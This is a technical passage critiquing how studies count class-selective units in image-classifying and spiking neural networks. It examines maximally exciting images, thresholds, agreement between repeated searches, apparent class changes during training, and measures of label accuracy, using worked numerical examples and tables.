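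Tausani and colleagues applied this to 77 class output units of a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes. When they made the images as different as possible in pixels, mainly brightness and contrast changed, and the units' activations fell by an average of only 34%. Changes to the representation in middle and late layers mainly affected texture and pose. A unit's MEI can therefore belong to a large family of images that activate the unit, which makes it less likely to be an isolated case.

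The family of near-equivalent images is not equally wide in every direction. When the group instead looked for small changes with a large effect, activations fell by 111% on average, to below zero. People and other networks were also much worse at recognising the near-equivalent images from the adversarially trained network when the search had altered its deep layers. For an ordinary ResNet-50, deeper changes made the images easier to recognise. Tausani and colleagues argue that MEIs alone give little insight into the range of images a unit responds to. Their search could reveal some of that range. For the invented ship-and-bird unit, an image of a bird could be far from the ship MEI but reduce the activation by only 4%, from 0.90 to 0.86.

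### Testing the inference on a particular unit

A direct way to look for hidden peaks is to reward later searches for differing from earlier ones. If s(x) is the similarity of an image to the first MEI, from 0 to 1, the next search can maximise

a(x) − λ · s(x)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.2, another ship with an activation of 0.90 and a similarity of 0.80 scores 0.74. A bird with an activation of 0.86 and a similarity of 0.30 scores 0.80, so the search would prefer the bird. The activation of each new image should accompany its class, because a large penalty will eventually produce different images that barely excite the unit.

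Even a diverse set of MEIs comes from the top of the unit's activation range, so responses at natural activation levels need a separate test. A researcher could find the range of activations that the most exciting 5% of photographs produce, then generate images from random latent codes and keep those whose activations fall within that range. If the unit's MEIs are ships but many of the matched images are birds, the class of the MEIs does not represent what the unit responds to at natural levels. Random codes are a better source of images than a search stopped early, which gave Borowski and colleagues featureless images. The generator's usual mix of classes would serve as a baseline.

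The most decisive test is whether the MEI's class predicts responses to photographs that were not used to choose it. Suppose every photograph gives the ship-and-bird unit the average response for its class, and a researcher must judge which of two photographs excites the unit more. Excluding ties, there are 17 equally likely pairs of classes: ships with each of the eight other classes, birds with each of those eight, and ships with birds. The rule "choose the ship, otherwise guess" is right for the first eight pairs, right half the time for the next eight, and wrong for the last, so its accuracy is 12/17, or 71%. If the researcher knows both peaks, the rule "choose the ship or the bird" is right in 16.5 of 17 cases on average, or 97%.

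Responses within a class vary, so the hit and false-alarm rates are also worth reporting. The test pairs should include photographs with moderate activations, since Borowski and colleagues used only extreme activations. The researcher should also make the same predictions from the labels of the photographs that most excite the unit, taken from a separate set. If the MEI's class predicts as well as those labels do, it fairly summarises the unit's ordinary responses, but if it predicts much worse, it describes only the unit's peak responses.

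## How thresholds and combined criteria change the count of selective units

Counting selective units requires a threshold for selectivity, even if an MEI predicts a unit's responses to photographs well. Pospelov and colleagues count a unit as selective if three searches agree and both confidence and activation meet 75% cut-offs. For each layer and epoch, they plot the share of units that meet the activation condition alone and the share that meet all three conditions. They base their claims about where and when selective units appear on the second share, which can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to class.

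### Strong responses without a preferred class

The activation condition does not depend on class. Suppose unit F reaches 0.90 of its maximum for its MEI and 0.85 for a typical photograph of anything. Unit G reaches 0.60 for its MEI, 0.55 for most photographs of horses and 0.05 for other photographs. F meets the condition and G fails it, although only G distinguishes horses from other things. F may also meet the other two conditions, because all three searches could find the image that raises its response from 0.85 to 0.90, and the classifier may give that image a high probability for one class. Subtracting each unit's median response to photographs from its response to the MEI would rank G above F, giving 0.05 for F and 0.55 for G.

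The activation condition can also lower the count for a whole layer. Suppose MEI activations are normally distributed in two layers, with means of 0.80 and 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.10 in both. About 69% of units in the first layer and 16% in the second exceed 0.75, or 44 and 10 units out of 64. If 80% of those units also meet both class conditions, the final counts are 35 and 8. The second layer appears to have less than a quarter as many selective units, even though units that exceed 0.75 are equally likely to meet the class conditions in both layers.

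This could affect layer 3.1, where MEIs excited their units less than in neighbouring layers, possibly because the searches stopped too early. Dividing the share of units that meet all three conditions by the share that meet the activation condition would remove much of the effect. In the invented example, this ratio is 80% for both layers. Readers can estimate the ratio from the two published plots.

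### A cut-off on a continuous scale

With ten classes, confidence can take any value from 0.10 to 1. The cut-off groups a unit at 0.76 with one at 0.99, and a unit at 0.74 with one at 0.15. Medical statisticians call this dichotomising and have long criticised it. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, point out that it makes individuals just above and just below the cut-off look very different even though they are very similar.

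Thresholding also wastes data. According to Altman and Royston, splitting a variable at its median reduces statistical power as much as discarding a third of the data. If the variable is normally distributed, the split multiplies its correlation with any outcome by about 0.80. The sample size needed to detect a correlation is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the correlation, so the split data give about as much power as 0.80² = 64% of the original sample.

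Pospelov and colleagues plan experiments that inhibit or excite single units, and the loss of information matters for these. If they used only the label "selective" or "not selective", and half the units were selective, 576 units would be about as informative as 367 with the full scores. If only 10% were selective, 576 units would be about as informative as 197 with the full scores.

Splitting a continuous measure into two groups can also hide the shape of its relationship with an outcome. In *Dealing with continuous variables and modelling non-linear associations in healthcare data*, Lopez-Ayala, Riley and colleagues (2025) illustrate this using data from 501 patients with acute meningitis. Splitting glucose in the spinal fluid at its median of 62 mg/dL suggests that bacterial meningitis is less likely at higher levels. A flexible curve shows the lowest odds at about 75 mg/dL and higher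 odds on both sides. Similarly, removing a unit might have the largest effect when its selectivity is intermediate, and comparing two groups of units split by selectivity could not reveal this.

Some cut-offs mark real boundaries. Lopez-Ayala and colleagues give the example of voting, where eligibility changes abruptly at 18. A confidence cut-off of 0.75 would also be fairly harmless if many units were near 1 and few were near 0.75. The last spiking layers may come close to this at epoch 700, since their MEIs form a sharp peak at low entropy. The middle layers, which produced the surprising 40%, are more likely to have units near the cut-off. Neurons in monkey visual cortex vary continuously in how few images excite them, so there is no obvious boundary between "sparse" and "non-sparse" neurons.

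How researchers choose the cut-off also matters. Altman and Royston warn most strongly against trying several and keeping the one that gives the most convincing result, because this exaggerates differences and produces false positives. Altman (1991), in *Categorising continuous variables*, says the key is to specify groups without examining the data. Pospelov and colleagues added their criterion only after analysing the entropy of the MEIs. They use 75% for both activation and confidence. Using the same round number for both doesn't suggest tuning, but they don't explain why they chose it.

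A count of selective units is easier to trust alongside a measure that does not need the same cut-off. Chavlis and Poirazi use a 40% cut-off, so a unit active for 41% of coats and 39% of shirts would count as responding only to coats. However, they also plot the entropy of the units' responses, excluding silent units, and find the same contrast between their two kinds of network.

### How much agreement between three searches is worth

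The stability condition is supposed to exclude units whose top class depends on the search. If independent searches end at class k with probability q_k whatever the unit, all three agree by chance with probability

q_1³ + q_2³ + … + q_10³

The probability that three independent searches all give the same class by chance is 1% if the ten classes are equally likely. If one class results from 40% of searches and the other nine share the rest equally, the probability is 0.064 + 0.003 = 0.067, or about 7%. Among 576 units, that is about 6 chance agreements in the first case and 38 in the second.

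However, the three PROTES variants are not independent, because they share an algorithm and a generator. For example, if a shared bias led all three searches to the same class in 30% of cases, regardless of the unit's selectivity, and the searches were otherwise independent, chance agreement would rise from 7% to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.067 = 35%. The true size of the shared bias is unknown. The criterion does not include the unrelated Portfolio search.

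Three searches are also too few to establish how reliably searches end at a class. If each independent search had only a 37% chance of ending at "horse", all three would still end there 5% of the time. Three agreeing searches are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a unit for which most searches end elsewhere. Ten agreeing searches would raise the lower limit on the share ending at that class from 37% to 74%.

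Requiring all three searches to agree also rejects some units that are selective. Suppose a unit really prefers horses and each search ends at a horse 90% of the time. All three do so only 73% of the time, so the requirement rejects more than a quarter of such units. Accepting two out of three would keep nearly all of them but admit far more units whose searches agree by chance.

| Rule, with independent searches | Keeps a unit with a 90% preference | Agreement by chance, equal classes | Agreement by chance, one class at 40% |
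|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 73% | 1% | 7% |
| At least 2 of 3 | 97% | 28% | 47% |
| At least 8 of 10 | 93% | below 0.001% | 1.2% |

Running more searches per unit improves both sides of the trade-off, which adjusting a rule for three searches cannot do. Ten searches per unit would be practical in an artificial network, though probably not in a living animal.

### Three conditions and a single count

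Suppose 80% of the units in a layer meet each condition. The share that meets all three could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. It is 80% if the same units fail every condition, and 40% if each condition excludes a different 20%. If the conditions are independent, it is 0.80³ = 51%. In general, for pass rates a, b and c,

max(0, a + b + c − 2) ≤ share meeting all three ≤ min(a, b, c)

The conditions are unlikely to be independent, since confidence and stability both depend on the classifier. An image with nearly equal probabilities for cat and dog fails the confidence condition, and its top class can easily change between searches.

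The final count also does not show which condition excluded the rest, so two layers can look identical in a plot of the composite criterion for different reasons. Suppose 40% of units in each layer meet all three conditions. In the first layer, 40% might meet the activation condition and 95% each of the confidence and stability conditions. Nearly all units in that layer would have MEIs with a clear class, but most would respond weakly. In the second, 95% might meet the activation condition, 40% the confidence condition and 90% the stability condition. Most units there would respond strongly, but most of their MEIs would have no clear class.

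The activation-only plot that Pospelov and colleagues provide would distinguish these two layers, but it cannot separate the effects of the confidence and stability conditions. If 60% of a layer's units met the activation condition and 40% met all three, a third of the strongly responding units failed at least one of the other two conditions. The plot would not show whether their classes were uncertain, conflicting or both. This matters during training, when the count can rise simply because the classifier grows more confident and more units meet the confidence condition.

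Neuroscientists have a similar problem identifying place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. *Evaluating place cell detection methods in Rats and Humans* describes the common practice of combining a threshold on spatial information, or a permutation test, with a minimum firing rate and stability across trials. These criteria correspond closely to the confidence, activation and stability conditions. Grijseels, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Choice of method of place cell classification determines the population of cells*, tested four detection methods on simulated and real recordings. As their title indicates, the method determined which cells they identified, so two studies can report similar numbers of place cells but identify different cells.

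### Units that appear to change class

A labile unit needs to pass for a second class only once during training, so every unit has repeated chances to qualify. If a unit that has not changed has a 1% chance of passing for a second class at each checkpoint, and the checkpoints are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in n checkpoints is

1 − 0.99^n

That is 10% for ten checkpoints, 39% for 50 and 63% for 100. The spiking network's 1,000 saved epochs could offer many such chances, which would inflate the final layer's 40% share of labile units. The weights change only slightly between neighbouring epochs, so the epochs are not independent and 50 checkpoints may offer far fewer than 50 separate chances. Even so, an error rate that hardly affects the count at one epoch can produce many labile units over a long training run.

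Units whose images lie between two classes are the most vulnerable. Consider a bird-ship unit whose three MEIs always activate it strongly and are so similar that the classifier gives all three the same probabilities. If the other eight classes have negligible probabilities, then

probability of bird = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

where d is the bird logit minus the ship logit. The unit passes as a bird unit if d is at least ln 3 = 1.10, and as a ship unit if d is −1.10 or lower. Suppose the unit's true preference stays fixed throughout training, but d varies from one checkpoint to the next around a constant average, with a standard deviation of 1. With an average of zero, the unit passes as a bird unit at 13.6% of checkpoints, as a ship unit at another 13.6%, and as neither at the rest.

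The following table gives the chance that the unit passes at least once for each class, and so counts as labile.

| Average d | Average lean | 5 checkpoints | 10 checkpoints | 20 checkpoints | 50 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 24% | 58% | 89% | over 99% |
| 1 | Moderately towards bird | 8% | 16% | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | Strongly towards bird | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 0.1% |

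None of these units changes its preference, but random variation makes the ambiguous ones appear to change, and the number of checkpoints largely determines how many of them do. Random variation rarely has this effect on the strongly bird-like unit, so a change from one clear class to another would still be meaningful.

The same problem affects when units first appear selective. Pospelov and colleagues plot the first epoch at which a strong MEI appears in each layer. Suppose a unit's true peak is slightly below the activation threshold, but its measured activation exceeds the threshold by chance at 5% of epochs. The first crossing would come after 20 epochs on average, and 87% of such units would have crossed by epoch 40. First crossings therefore tend to date strong responses too early. Staying above the threshold afterwards is better evidence of a strong response.

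It would help to count a class only if it persists for several consecutive checkpoints. It would also help to repeat all the searches on a single saved network and count how many units change class even though the network is fixed. If 15% of units appeared to change class over ten repetitions, then a rate of 40% over ten epochs would include substantial search noise. This test does not capture changes in the classifier, and controlling for those requires a fixed readout.

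### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A unit can meet all three conditions and still have the wrong label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) introduces two tests of whether a measure can detect such errors. Both start with a correct label for a unit. The missing-labels test removes the label from a random half of the inputs that have it, which makes it too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to random inputs until about twice as many have it, which makes it too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score after either change.

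Their illustration uses six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pet" unit responds only to the dogs and the cat. All the pictures that activate it fit the label "pet", but they also all fit "animal". The share of activating pictures that fit the label is therefore 1 in both cases, and cannot be used to tell that "animal" is too broad. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both activate the unit and fit the label, divided by the number that do either or both. The IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.50 for "animal".

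Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures on units from vision and language models. A measure passed a test if its score fell for more than 90% of units. Only five passed both the missing-labels test and the extra-labels test: correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score, IoU and the area under the precision–recall curve. The share of activating inputs that fit the label did not fall for any unit in the extra-labels test. They call this measure recall, and it corresponds to the precision of top photographs in the AlexNet studies. The AUC used in CoSy, which they call inverse AUC, fell for only 53% of units in the missing-labels test. Most failures occurred because the measures handle rare labels badly.

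These tests do not apply directly to the composite criterion, which uses no labelled images, but the criterion can produce both errors. A unit that responds only to white horses seen from the side could pass as a "horse" unit, although that label is too broad. The pet unit could pass as a "dog" unit if all its searches ended at dogs, although that label is too narrow. Raising the confidence or activation cut-offs would not prevent either error, because the MEIs can show a clear horse or dog and strongly activate the unit.

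Oikarinen and colleagues also compared how well the measures ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for units with known functions. Correlation scored 0.88, F1 and IoU 0.81, and the measure they call recall 0.67, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Measures that used the full range of activations did somewhat better than those that first split them into "high" and "low". Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the split loses information and that no single threshold works well for all units. Altman and Royston make the same objection to dichotomising.

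### What a combined criterion does well

Combining conditions is still a sensible way to choose units for closer study. Suppose that 100 of the 576 units are truly selective, that each condition passes 90% of them and 20% of the others, and that the conditions are independent within each group.

| Rule | Selective units on the list | Other units on the list | Share of the list that is selective |
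|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 90 | 95 | 49% |
| All three | 73 | 4 | 95% |

An experimenter with time to examine 80 units would much prefer the second list. The improvement depends on the three conditions wrongly passing different units. If the same 95 unselective units passed all three, the combined rule would keep them all. The activation condition probably does pass different unselective units from the class conditions, because it measures the unit and they measure the image.

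The second list is less useful for estimating how many units are selective, since it has 77 units when the true number is 100. The estimate could be worse in another layer, where the conditions have different error rates. A criterion can therefore work well for choosing units to inspect but badly for comparing layers or stages of training.

In medicine, *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* similarly accepts that decisions require categories but stresses that statistical analysis does not. *Statistical Analysis in the German National Cohort (NAKO)* notes that cut-offs are also easy to communicate and allow comparison with earlier studies that used the same ones. *Cumulative Frameworks as a Pragmatic Alternative to Multivariable Modeling* defends using preset cut-offs when a dataset contains too few events to fit a continuous model reliably. That argument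 has little force for an artificial network, where more units and more searches require only computing time, but it is stronger for a recording session that yields only a few neurons.

### Reporting the counts

Histograms of activation, confidence and entropy for each layer would show whether the cut-offs fall in a gap between groups of units or at values that many units are close to. Counts of the units that meet each condition, each pair of conditions and all three would show which conditions the other units failed. Suppose a layer of 64 units has the following results.

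| Conditions met | Units |
|---|---|
| Activation | 40 |
| Confidence | 44 |
| Stability | 48 |
| Activation and confidence | 30 |
| Activation and stability | 33 |
| Confidence and stability | 38 |
| All three | 26 |

These seven numbers are enough to work out every combination. For example, 38 − 26 = 12 units meet both class conditions and fail only on activation, 33 − 26 = 7 fail only on confidence, and 30 − 26 = 4 fail only on stability. A longer search could therefore add up to 12 units to the count without changing the images' classes, so the layer's total of 26 is hard to interpret without checking the search.

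A threshold sweep repeats the count at many cut-offs. Pospelov and colleagues use 75% for both activation and confidence, so a simple sweep can apply the same cut-off to both and needs only the lower of each unit's two scores. A unit with an activation of 0.90 and a confidence of 0.78 passes at any cut-off up to 0.78. A comparison of two 64-unit layers, counting only units whose searches agree, might look like this.

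| Shared cut-off | Layer X | Layer Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 35 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 28 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 22 |

At a cut-off of 0.75, the two layers have almost the same number of selective units. Layer X has more units with moderate scores and layer Y has more with high scores, so a claim that either layer is "more selective" depends on the cut-off. The claim would be much safer if one layer had more selective units at every cut-off. A fuller sweep would vary the confidence and activation cut-offs separately, because a confidence of 0.75 is not equivalent to an activation of 0.75.

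Random generator images make a poor baseline for the combined criterion. They rarely excite a given unit strongly, so nearly all of them would fail the activation condition, and the baseline would be close to zero even if the class conditions were easy to meet. A better baseline would apply only the class conditions to images from imitation searches like those of Rose and colleagues, which aim for a random latent code instead of a high activation. Running all three PROTES variants towards the same code would also reproduce much of their dependence on one another.

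Counts from 64 units are also imprecise. If "up to 40%" in the intermediate layers means 26 of 64 units, and the 64 were a random sample of their layer, the 95% confidence interval is 29% to 53%. The figure is also the maximum over several layers, which tends to overestimate the highest true rate. If five intermediate layers all had a true rate of 30%, the highest observed rate would average about 37% because of sampling error.

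The uncertainty about an individual unit's class is also worth reporting. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) does this for verbal descriptions by repeating the explanation method on resampled data and returning a set of likely concepts, with a lower bound on the probability that the set includes the right one. Similarly, repeated searches could label the bird-ship unit "bird or ship" instead of switching it between the two classes. The guarantee assumes that the right concept is among the candidates, so it would not cover a unit that responds to any elongated diagonal shape if the candidates were the ten CIFAR-10 classes.
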